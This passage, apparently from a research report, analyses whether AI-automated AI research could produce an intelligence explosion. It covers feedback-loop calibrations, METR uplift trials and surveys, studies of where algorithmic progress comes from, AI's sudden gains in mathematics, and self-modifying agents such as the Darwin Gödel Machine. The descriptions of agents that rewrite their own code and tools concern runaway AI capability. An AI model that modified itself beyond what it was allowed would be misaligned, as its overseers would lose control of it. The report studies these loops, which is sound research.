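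r falls by the same amount with each doubling of software and reaches zero at the limit. Every run therefore ends in a plateau, but runs that start with r above 1 accelerate before they level off.

The distance to the limit is the least certain of the four. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a person's learning up to age 30 takes about 10^24 operations, and assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28. Allowing for uncertainty, that leaves two to six orders of magnitude before AI learns as efficiently as a person. They add another four to ten for better data, learning methods free of the brain's physical constraints, and easier communication between copies. They say these figures involve a lot of guesswork, and that the total is far larger than any recorded gain in training efficiency.

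They measure results in years of overall AI progress at recent rates, which they attribute half to software and half to more computing power. Three years of progress from software alone therefore takes six years' worth of software advances. They find about a 60% chance of at least three years of progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of at least ten. The chances of the same progress within four months are about 40% and 10%. Thirty years of progress in one year would need about 30 orders of magnitude of room for improvement, or a fundamentally different approach to AI.

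With every quantity in their method set to its median, software first doubles in about 11 days, compared with three months before automation. The doublings get shorter for about three months, but the pace peaks only about 16% above its starting level before r falls below 1 and progress slows. After a year, software has doubled about 26 times, equal to a little over three years of overall progress. Nearly all the speed comes from the initial eightfold jump, and the feedback loop adds very little.

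In the median case, then, the company's progress would speed up suddenly and then slowly lose speed, which is closer to a large one-off gain than to a runaway process. Making ten years of progress in one year generally requires software to have more than 10 orders of magnitude of room to improve, and r to stay high until software is close to the limit.

Davidson and Houlden also tested a version in which the company spends some of its gains on shortening training runs, and another in which automation arrives gradually. Neither changed the main result. The gradual version addresses the objection that earlier AI systems would already have found the easiest improvements. Both versions still assume that thinking can partly replace experiments at any scale, so neither tests what would happen if experiments set a firm limit.

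## Estimating how strong the loop is now

Loop strength is the product of three quantities: the return to research, how much capability rises when algorithms improve, and how much research effort rises when capability does. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues published what they call a very rough calibration. Their figures imply a loop strength of about 0.56, so the loop would have to be almost twice as strong to sustain acceleration by itself. Other defensible inputs give values from about 0.1 to nearly 1, mostly because it is uncertain how much extra research better AI makes possible.

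### Return to research

The return to research is growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by growth in research effort. For efficiency growth, Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and others that the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year.

Research effort is harder to measure because it combines people with chips. Cunningham and colleagues weight each input by its share of research spending. This works if laboratories shift money between staff and chips until another dollar spent on either would bring the same progress. At that point, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which research effort rises when that input grows by one percent.

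Outsiders do not know these shares, but the shares for people and chips make little difference to the estimate. Staff numbers at the leading laboratories have grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so any weighted average of the two lies between 2 and 3.3. Cunningham and colleagues use 3. At that rate, research effort grows as fast as efficiency, so the return to research is 1.

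The compute used to run AI researchers could substantially change this estimate. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If such work averaged 5% of research spending while growing at that pace, total research effort would be growing about 4.5-fold a year instead of threefold, and the return to research would be about 0.73.

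Estimates of algorithmic progress differ even more. Hans Gundlach and colleagues put it at 2.5-fold a year for pretraining the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. Estimates that also cover later training range from 3.5-fold to tenfold. Tenfold growth would give a return of 2.1, because the model uses logarithmic growth rates, on which tenfold growth is about twice as fast as threefold. Researchers can't easily resolve the disagreement because they have little reliable information on the training compute of models released since 2024.

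*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises another model of the loop, estimated by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. They find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress has required more research spending, and they conclude that ideas are probably getting harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues already assume this, so the finding supports their model but doesn't show whether the return is nearer 1 or 2.

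### From better algorithms to higher scores

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Across AI models, a tenfold increase in training compute goes with a rise of about 15 points. One percent more compute therefore adds about 0.065 points, which is a response of 6.5 in the model's units.

They apply the same figure to algorithms, reasoning that a method which halves the compute needed should help as much as doubling the compute. The gap Gundlach found between large and small models weakens that reasoning. The slope could also be too steep, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, and a simple comparison across models attributes some of the effect of better methods to compute.

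The uncertainties in the return and the response partly cancel when the two are multiplied, because their product is the number of index points that better algorithms add each year, divided by the yearly growth in research effort. With a response of 6.5, algorithms add about 7 points a year if efficiency triples every year, and 15 if it grows tenfold.

Claude's score rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and Claude Opus 4.8 (mid-2026), or roughly 12 points a year from all sources, including any growth in compute. Even if the whole gain came from better algorithms, the product would be about 11, compared with 6.5 in the calibration and 14 with tenfold progress. Tenfold progress and a response of 6.5 therefore can't both be right for Claude.

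### What a fourfold uplift implies

With a return of 1 and a response of 6.5, the loop sustains itself if each additional index point raises research effort by about 15% (1/6.5 ≈ 0.154). Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive for the loop to sustain itself.

Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence on this quantity, so they estimate it from uplift, the number of times more work a person gets done with AI than without it. They take uplift to have been about 1 (no gain) when Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared, because estimates from that time did not conclusively show a gain. Staff surveyed for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, reported an uplift of 4. A fourfold increase over 16 points is a compound gain of about 9% per point, or 8.7% as a logarithmic rate. Multiplying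 0.087 by 6.5 gives a loop strength of 0.56.

The comparison mixes models, because the 16 points run to Opus 4.8 but the staff were describing Mythos Preview. A larger problem is that it treats a gain in people's productivity as an equal gain in total research effort. Cunningham and colleagues point out that labour is only part of research. If labour and experiments matter equally, making people four times as productive only doubles research effort, and the loop strength falls to 0.28. If labour has a weight of one third, the loop strength falls to 0.19.

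They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they treat the 9% as generous. But the 9% is an average since early 2025, and they expect the effect of each point to be growing. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

### Why trials stopped working

The obvious way to measure uplift is to let people use AI on some tasks and not on others. METR did this between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Fortune reported that the developers had expected AI to speed them up, but tasks took 19% longer with it, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The tools have changed so much since then that the trial is now mainly of historical interest, but it is still important because it showed that people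 can misjudge how AI affects their own speed.

METR started a larger trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Together they submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. METR considers these results unreliable because the people and tasks most affected by AI were often missing.

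Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably led more to refuse. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 by hand. Another completed none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI.

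Suppose a developer has equally long tasks, and AI saves 10% of the time on half of them and 90% on the other half. The average saving is 50%. If the developer submits only the tasks where AI saves little, even a perfectly run trial will measure a saving of only 10%.

Timing became unreliable too. Developers who set an agent to work often switched to another task while they waited, so it was unclear how long either task took. Some also said the quality of their work differed with and without AI. METR thinks developers were probably faster by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much faster. These problems get worse as AI improves, because working without it becomes a bigger sacrifice.

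### Speed, value and self-report

Researchers can also survey workers about AI's effect on their work, which doesn't require taking away their tools. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed and, across three versions of the question, between 1.4 and 2 times for value.

Speed and value can differ because people change what they do when some of their work takes less time. For example, a researcher with a 40-hour week might use AI to finish their usual work in 20 hours. Their next experiment won't be ready until Monday, so they spend the other 20 hours building charts and dashboards with AI. These would have taken 80 hours without AI, but they are only as useful as 10 hours of the usual work.

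This researcher could truthfully report three different uplifts. They did their usual work twice as fast. Everything they produced in the 40-hour week would have taken 120 hours without AI, a threefold speedup. But that output was worth only as much as 50 hours of their usual work, so the value of their week rose by a factor of 1.25. The last figure is the closest to what matters for the loop, because extra output such as unneeded dashboards does little to produce the next model.

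AI can also raise value more than speed, for example by enabling an important project that nobody could have done before. METR still expects that speed usually overstates value.

People also misjudge what they would have done without AI, even if they understand the question. Developers in the early 2025 trial thought AI had made their tasks take roughly a fifth less time, but the tasks took about a fifth longer, a gap of about 40 percentage points. METR employees, who know this result well, reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the 2026 survey. They may be better calibrated or overcorrecting.

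METR examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample was far from random. Heavy users of AI reported larger gains, and if they were also more likely to answer, the medians are too high for technical workers in general. The medians could still be too low for the leading laboratories, whose staff have better models.

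The trend in such surveys may be more reliable than the level. Respondents put the value of AI at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times for March 2027. That is a rise of 54% in the first year and an expected 25% in the second, so the typical respondent did not expect their uplift to accelerate.

Anthropic's fourfold figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on its research teams. Anthropic asked them how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI, on projects they would have done anyway. This wording should exclude the dashboards, though METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys still include such extra work. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower than 4.

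### Comparing research decisions

Even if AI helped greatly with carrying out experiments, people would still have to choose which ones to run. Anthropic therefore tested how well its models choose the next step. It reviewed sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing, and picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track.

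Each model saw only the work up to the detour and proposed what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether this proposal was better than the researcher's. Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

These percentages do not show that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff, because the 129 cases were selected for weak human choices. A model with worse judgement overall could probably still do better in many of them. Anthropic acknowledges this and uses the human choice only as a fixed baseline for comparing models.

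The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, although with 129 moments, chance could move either figure by 8 or 9 percentage points. The judge could also see the outcome of the researcher's choice but not of the model's suggestion, which nobody carried out and which might have been another detour. A Claude judge may also be biased toward the kind of answer that Claude gives.

Cunningham and colleagues list the comparison among the best evidence for acceleration. It suggests that AI is improving at a part of research that people still mostly do themselves. But it doesn't provide a number for the model, because nobody knows how much faster a laboratory progresses when it gets somewhat better at choosing its next step.

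### Whether experiments hold back the gain

When people work faster on the same chips, the speedup in research depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. The table assumes that labour and experimental compute start out equally important.

| How well labour can replace experiments | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly, as in a project that spends half its time waiting for results | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
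| Moderately, the assumption behind a weight of one half | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| Easily (an elasticity of substitution of 2) | 4.3 times | 30 times |

The rows are fairly close at a tenfold uplift but far apart at a hundredfold, so measurements made now may be compatible with very different futures.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who both later worked on the September calibration, used changes in relative prices to try to find out which assumption is right. Suppose chips become cheaper compared with researchers. If laboratories then spend a larger share of their money on chips, they can replace one with the other fairly easily. If that share falls, they need the two in more or less fixed proportions.

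Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive, partly because the data are poor. It is also unclear whether laboratories need more compute per experiment as their models grow. If small experiments remain informative, cheaper chips make experiments cheaper. But if a useful experiment must be nearly full size, experiments may have become more expensive despite cheaper chips, because training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year. So the same spending records can lead to opposite conclusions, depending on what counts as one experiment.

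Laboratories use a lot of compute for experiments. One estimate for 2024 is that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute went into final training runs, and the rest into experiments. This shows that experiments are valuable, but a company with plenty of chips might run many of them even if thinking could replace them.

Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, cites another figure from OpenAI. The company used 124 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads or writes) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. On average, one percent more tokens went with about 0.1% more experiments. A shortage of chips would produce this pattern, but so would researchers using most of the extra tokens for other work, such as writing code, checking results or choosing between ideas. If they chose better ideas, 1.6 times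 as many experiments could have brought much more than 1.6 times the progress.

### Why Naam and Cotra reach different numbers

Naam used the model of Cunningham and colleagues to estimate that the loop must become five to ten times stronger. That corresponds to a current loop strength of 0.1 to 0.2, well below 0.56. Naam calls his calibration tentative. The following calculations show that ordinary disagreements about uplift and the weight of labour are enough to produce numbers in his range. They all spread the uplift over the same 16 index points.

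| Uplift and how much of it counts | Extra research effort per index point | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold, counted in full | 8.7% | 0.56 |
| Fourfold, counted in full, with all of Claude's gains due to better algorithms | 8.7% | 0.95 |
| Fourfold, labour half of research effort | 4.3% | 0.28 |
| Fourfold, labour a third of research effort | 2.9% | 0.19 |
| From 1.3 to 2, as in METR's survey, counted in full | 2.7% | 0.18 |
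| From 1.3 to 2, labour half of research effort | 1.3% | 0.09 |
| Tenfold, labour half of research effort | 7.2% | 0.47 |

Every row is below 1, including the two most favourable to acceleration. But nearly all depend on the 16 points being right, and the five with a fourfold or tenfold uplift also assume that AI gave no help at the start.

The tenfold uplift in the last row comes from Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, whose assessment of Anthropic found that capability there had been improving about twice as fast as in the year before, probably mostly because of AI. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, reasons backwards from this result to the uplift that could have caused it:

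1. Capability grows through both training compute and better methods. If each used to contribute half of the growth and only methods speed up, they have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If methods used to contribute two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
2. Better methods come from labour and experiments. If these are equally important and the chips stay the same, the uplift to labour has to be the square of the speed-up in methods, or 4 to 9.
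3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. After several months of this, Cotra guesses that the necessary uplift is about 10.

Cotra means that each researcher gets ten days of work done in a day, which is more than a team of ten would do, because a team loses some effort to coordination. Anthropic staff have informally reported an uplift of about 12 from the company's internal models. The agreement is encouraging but not strong support, because people have badly misjudged their own speed before and the calculation is very uncertain.

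Cotra's second step depends on how well labour can replace experiments, which is unsettled. If labour replaces them poorly, no uplift could more than double research effort, so AI-assisted labour alone could not have made methods improve 2.5 or 3 times as fast. So if METR's assessment is right, either labour can replace experiments fairly well or Anthropic has also been getting many more useful experiments out of its chips.

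Giving labour less weight raises Cotra's number, because labour input then has to grow more to explain a given speed-up, but it also lowers loop strength, because the same uplift contributes less to research. Someone could therefore believe both that researchers have become more than ten times as productive and that the loop is far too weak to sustain itself.

Uplift also differs from loop strength because it describes how much AI helps now compared with having no AI, while loop strength depends on how much more the next improvement in AI will help. If uplift jumped to 10 and stayed there, research would speed up at first and then slow down as ideas became harder to find.

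For the same reason, an average since early 2025 can hide a recent change. Suppose uplift at Anthropic really did rise from 4 in March 2026 to 12 in November. With labour counted in full, the loop would have been above its threshold over that period if the index rose by fewer than about 7 points. With labour at half weight, the index would have had to rise by fewer than 4. This assumes that the other two numbers in the calibration were still right.

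Cotra's third step leads to a testable prediction. The calibration assumes that research effort tripled every year before AI made much difference. If methods now improve twice as fast as they did then, sustaining that pace with labour at half weight requires an uplift of 4 at the outset, 10 after five months and 36 after a year. The required uplift therefore grows ninefold a year, whereas the rise from 4 to 12 in eight months is equivalent to about fivefold a year, if an informal report and a poll are comparable at all. If uplift keeps growing more slowly than required, progress will slow, even while every researcher gets far more done than they could without AI.

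## Checking whether progress comes in small steps or large jumps

The estimates of loop strength treat algorithmic efficiency as growing at a steady yearly rate. People who expect bounded improvement similarly describe progress as a long series of reliable, limited gains. Both assumptions are safe only if past progress came from many small steps rather than a few large jumps.

One hundred gains of 1% multiply efficiency by 2.7, the same as a single 2.7-fold gain. Suppose a field makes about 100 of the small gains a year, at random and independently. The count will usually vary by about 10 either way, so efficiency will usually rise between 2.4-fold and 3-fold in a year. If the field instead makes one large gain a year on average, 37% of years bring no progress and 26% bring at least a sevenfold rise. Average growth on a logarithmic scale is the same in both cases, but over ten years, chance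 typically makes a forecast wrong by a factor of 1.4 with small gains and 23 with large ones.

### Taking the gains apart

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months (range 5 to 14), which adds up to a roughly 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions responsible.

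They started with ablation experiments, which change one part of a system and measure the effect. They took a small Transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, and replaced its modern components with older versions. The components they replaced included the rule that adjusts the parameters during training and the way the network represents word order. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and some made almost no difference.

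The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from an older design to the Transformer, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but all the changes together gave only 7.9-fold. Including published estimates for three things the team did not test, such as better training data, raised the total to about 76-fold, still short of 22,000-fold by a factor of 290.

Most of the missing gain appeared when the team varied the size of the models. The older design, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), was standard for language before the Transformer appeared in 2017. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the avoidable part of the loss by about 19% for Transformers and 14% for LSTMs, so the Transformer's advantage roughly doubles with each such increase. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach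 a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that the advantage was 77-fold at 2017 compute budgets and about 350-fold at 2023 budgets.

The second large change was in how developers divided additional compute between larger networks and more training text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended using most of it for a larger network, so a developer with ten times the compute would use 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, a DeepMind team found that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2 in this case. The two methods perform almost equally well at small scales, but at the scale of 2023 budgets the newer one reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7, assuming developers had previously followed the older advice.

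All the other improvements in the reconstruction together contribute a factor of 2.6, bringing the total gain to a factor of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the two large changes account for 88% of the total.

The exact total is uncertain because the team extrapolated to 10^22 operations from experiments that used at most about 10^18. If the difference in slope between the two designs is 25% smaller or larger than measured, the total could be from 485 to about 36,000, even when the curves are made to match the experimental results. The two large changes still account for most of the gain across that range. Their share may even understate how much of the gain depends on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies of mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each fragment of text.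 Gundlach and colleagues counted this design as a constant twofold gain, but the studies found gains of 7-fold and 20-fold that kept growing with compute.

### How one invention can look like steady progress

Training compute for notable models grew about fourfold a year, and the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with compute, so measured efficiency would have kept rising even if nobody had invented anything after 2017. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of models that share one modern design and differ only in size. The models' efficiency grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but doesn't grow when measured against an ordinary Transformer. A forecaster who extrapolates the 63% is therefore assuming that computing budgets will keep growing at the same rate.

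This matters for the feedback loop because the usual thought experiment holds compute fixed, which would end the gains from running old inventions on bigger computers. New inventions would still help, but each would deliver its whole benefit at once. If laboratories had already had 2023 budgets in 2017, the Transformer would have brought a roughly 350-fold gain in one step. Software progress on a fixed stock of chips should therefore be more uneven than past progress, whatever its average speed.

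The average yearly gain could also be lower if computing budgets stayed small. With a budget of only 10^16 operations, all the improvements from 2012 to 2023 together give a gain of about 20-fold, or 1.3-fold a year, compared with 2.1-fold a year when budgets grow. A calculation that credits researchers with the whole 2.1 overstates the return to research. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that essentially all models of a software-driven explosion make this mistake, and that this is a reason to think an explosion less likely. It also argues that some of the models assume too little yearly progress, which is a reason to think an explosion more likely.

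Forethought adds that the size of past steps may not be a good guide to the size of steps on larger computers. If each new scale makes a different set of methods worthwhile, the next set could contain several inventions as important as the Transformer, or none.

### How much of the progress is in the data

*Algorithmic progress in language models* covered only pretraining. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, updated the estimate using a capability score that combines 38 benchmarks. To separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models. The training recipe stays the same within a generation, so differences in score measure the effect of extra compute. They attributed the rest of the rise in the best models' scores to better methods, which they estimated made training six times more efficient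 each year. The estimate depends heavily on which generation is used, with Llama 2 implying a fourfold yearly gain and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold one.

Epoch AI's best guess is that efficiency improves tenfold a year, including gains from later training. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier, yet the two models' designs are not very different. Scale and data could each explain part of this.

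Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that better training data explains most algorithmic progress. His main example is Qwen3, which has nearly the same architecture as Llama 2 but gets far better results. Llama 2 was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, whereas Qwen3 was trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Millidge compares Qwen3 to a child whose parents have prepared them for an exam since birth, and Llama 2 to one who wanders in unprepared. He admits that he is arguing from experience without detailed evidence, and proposes testing the claim by training old and new designs on both old and new data.

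Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a small version of this experiment. They took one public training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of them, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10^19 operations, newer data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency and newer recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. The product of these gains is 44-fold, but using the newest recipe with the newest data gave only about a 15-fold gain. As in Gundlach's ablations, calculating the total from separate improvements exaggerates their combined effect.

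The two studies seem to disagree about what drives progress because each used a design that hid the other's main finding. Gundlach and colleagues measured loss on one fixed collection of web text, so they could not detect the benefit of choosing better text. Patel and Han's recipes all use Transformers, so their record begins after the largest jump in Gundlach's account. Their models were also too small to benefit much from methods that help more at larger scales. Patel and Han think that newer recipes were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, and that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which can absorb a lot of poor text.

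| Estimate | What it covers | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 1.8 to 5.3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Reconstruction from experiments, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | 1.8 to 2.6 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmark score | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Patel and Han | Small models, data and recipes, 2019–2025 | 1.6-fold | 1.5 to 1.7 |
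| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

The studies with narrow ranges measured the least. Patel and Han's figure is precise for small models and public datasets, and Gundlach's range accounts only for uncertainty in the slope.

Progress in data looks more like reliable, limited steps than progress in architecture does. Companies pay experts to write examples for one skill after another, and each batch improves mainly the skill it targets. Better filtering is also limited, because it selects from a fixed stock of web pages. But the researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out to Patel and Han that automated researchers could simply try out changes to training data, so this kind of progress might speed up a lot. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that the need for data would slow such an acceleration but not stop it.

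### Smooth curves with jumps inside them

Scaling laws can be smooth even if progress comes in jumps, because each curve describes a single training recipe. In Gundlach's experiments, a simple power law accounts for at least 98% of the variation in loss as compute grows. This is good evidence that more compute will bring predictable gains, but it doesn't show that inventions arrive on a regular schedule.

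Averaging also hides jumps. If 1,000 skills each went from useless to reliable in a single week, with those weeks spread evenly over ten years, about two skills would become reliable each week and the average score would rise steadily. Someone whose job depends on one of those skills would still see a sudden change. Pretraining loss and capability indexes are both averages of this kind.

The average rate of progress can also change. In Ho and colleagues' 2025 analysis, the best models' scores rose by about 0.35 points a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. Their method also detected acceleration in 38% of simulated records that had none, so this result would be weak evidence alone, but METR's time horizons show a similar change in 2024. The faster pace largely coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so a single new technique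 may have raised the average rate. The technique would not necessarily keep raising it, because a gain in one part of development may produce only a temporary acceleration.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics shows how quickly a field can change. In Epoch AI's January 2026 interview *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt called gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, a good baseline for what AI could do. By the end of July, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*, mathematicians were announcing that conjectures open for 30 and 153 years had been resolved. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal models.

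djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four. An older estimate gives a sense of the normal pace. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found that notable conjectures have a half-life of about 100 years, although its sample was probably biased. At that rate, a list of 100 would lose one problem roughly every 17 months.

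Less famous problems used to be solved at a faster rate, but still one at a time. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that a website tracking the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős changed 111 from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, including some that people had solved years before. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems in a single day. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the results were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases.

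Steady improvement in ability can produce a sudden burst of results when a model reaches the level of difficulty where many problems lie, provided that attempts are cheap. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and spent very roughly $100 to $1,000 of computing on each result. If a hundred problems are just beyond one model's ability, a slightly better model run on the whole list may solve them all within days.

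A wave of solutions like this also uses up the available problems. If the pace of the past six months continued, the remaining 68 problems in djbinder's top 100 would last about another year. Mathematicians will pose new ones, but clearing an old list quickly is not evidence that each solution makes the next one easier. The count shows how abruptly AI can overtake a field, but not whether the field then keeps accelerating.

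### Whether AI research will follow

Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who co-wrote the data experiment, both think AI research may see the same kind of rapid progress as mathematics. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), which also contains the company's record of pretraining loss, calls it conceivable that AI will bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel cites the speed of progress in mathematics as a major reason he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. The comparison is somewhat persuasive because inventing training methods draws on mathematics and programming, and AI is now very good at both.

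One objection is that proofs are easier to check than training methods. Of OpenAI's October results, 42% came with a complete proof that a computer can check. Experts have to spend time checking the others, and Leech and colleagues counted three withdrawals and 14 repairs within days. But a correct proof stays correct, whereas a training method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described this as a common problem. Rejecting a method because it looks mediocre on a small model is just as serious a mistake, since the method may turn out to be as important as the Transformer.

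A typical large training run in 2023 used as much compute as about 1,300 runs at the top of Patel and Han's range. An AI system could search widely at that small scale, but it could run very few tests at the scale where the biggest inventions of the past showed their full value.

Gundlach's experiments weaken this reply, however. Final runs of three days on eight graphics chips that were already old were enough to show that Transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs. An automated researcher could look for the same sign in new designs by testing each at several small sizes and comparing the slopes. But Gundlach and colleagues already knew which design had won, and their projected total still varied more than 70-fold with a modest change in the slope. A laboratory can probably use small experiments to choose which ideas deserve an expensive test, but not to predict how much those ideas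 will be worth.

Mathematics is therefore the best guide to the parts of AI research where tests are quick and their results hold at full scale. One such part is making code run faster, where systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve have found many of their modest gains. Choosing training data may be another, if the results carry over to large models. Many small improvements would matter even if nothing else changed. In Gundlach's reconstruction, small improvements made up about 12% of the growth in efficiency on a logarithmic scale, so finding them ten times as fast would roughly double the overall growth rate until they ran out. One more invention on the scale of the Transformer could outweigh all of them, but there have been too few such inventions to estimate when the next will come.

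## Testing self-improvement loops on a small scale

Researchers can stop a small self-improvement loop, change one thing and start it again, which a laboratory can't easily do with its own work. They can also score the system as it runs and see whether its gains grow or shrink. In recent experiments, AI agents have rewritten their own tools, searched for faster algorithms and tried to invent training methods. Several made real gains, but none has shown gains that keep growing.

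### An agent that rewrites its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that edits its own program. The original Gödel machine had to prove that a change was beneficial, whereas Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, simply test each change. They started with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a short program that let the model run commands and edit files. Each round has four steps:

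1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few descendants, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent goes through the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code.
3. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks, and then 50 more if it can still edit code. The most promising agents attempt 200 in total.
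4. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise the system discards it.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, up from 20% for the first agent. That is an average gain of about 0.4 percentage points a round, but progress was uneven. Two of the best agent's ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored worse than their own parents. The best agent appeared after round 56, in the last third of the run, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues leave open whether more rounds would have helped. One run took about two weeks.

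Both scores are low by current standards, so the most useful result now is a comparison with a second version of the loop, in which the original agent made every change. Better agents could not help find later improvements in that version, and its gains tapered off quickly. The comparison is direct evidence of feedback, because the agents that were better at programming were also better at improving agents. It does not show acceleration, which would require the gains per round to grow.

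Some of the measured improvement was luck. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used during the search but from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, so nearly a third of the apparent gain disappeared. The rest seems to be real, since the gains carried over to another model and another benchmark. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 59.5% of the tasks, while the original agent solved 19%. The same evolved design also doubled the original score on Polyglot, which was not used in its search.

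The model's weights, the benchmark and the rules for managing the archive stayed fixed throughout. Zhang, Hu and colleagues expect that later agents could rewrite their own training code and produce a new model, but they did not try this because it would take too much computation.

### Letting the loop change more of itself

Several successors loosen one of these restrictions. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a score for an agent's whole line of descendants. This helps when a mediocre agent is a good starting point for better ones. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while working on a task. Chen and colleagues describe the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which changes the tests along with the agents because a fixed test may become less informative as agents improve.

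*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) changed the part of the self-improvement loop that determines what to improve next. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people had written the procedure that turns test results into instructions for the next change, and agents could not edit it. The design also relied on agents getting better at modifying themselves as they got better at their task. That is a reasonable assumption for programming, but an agent that gets better at writing poetry may not get better at editing code.

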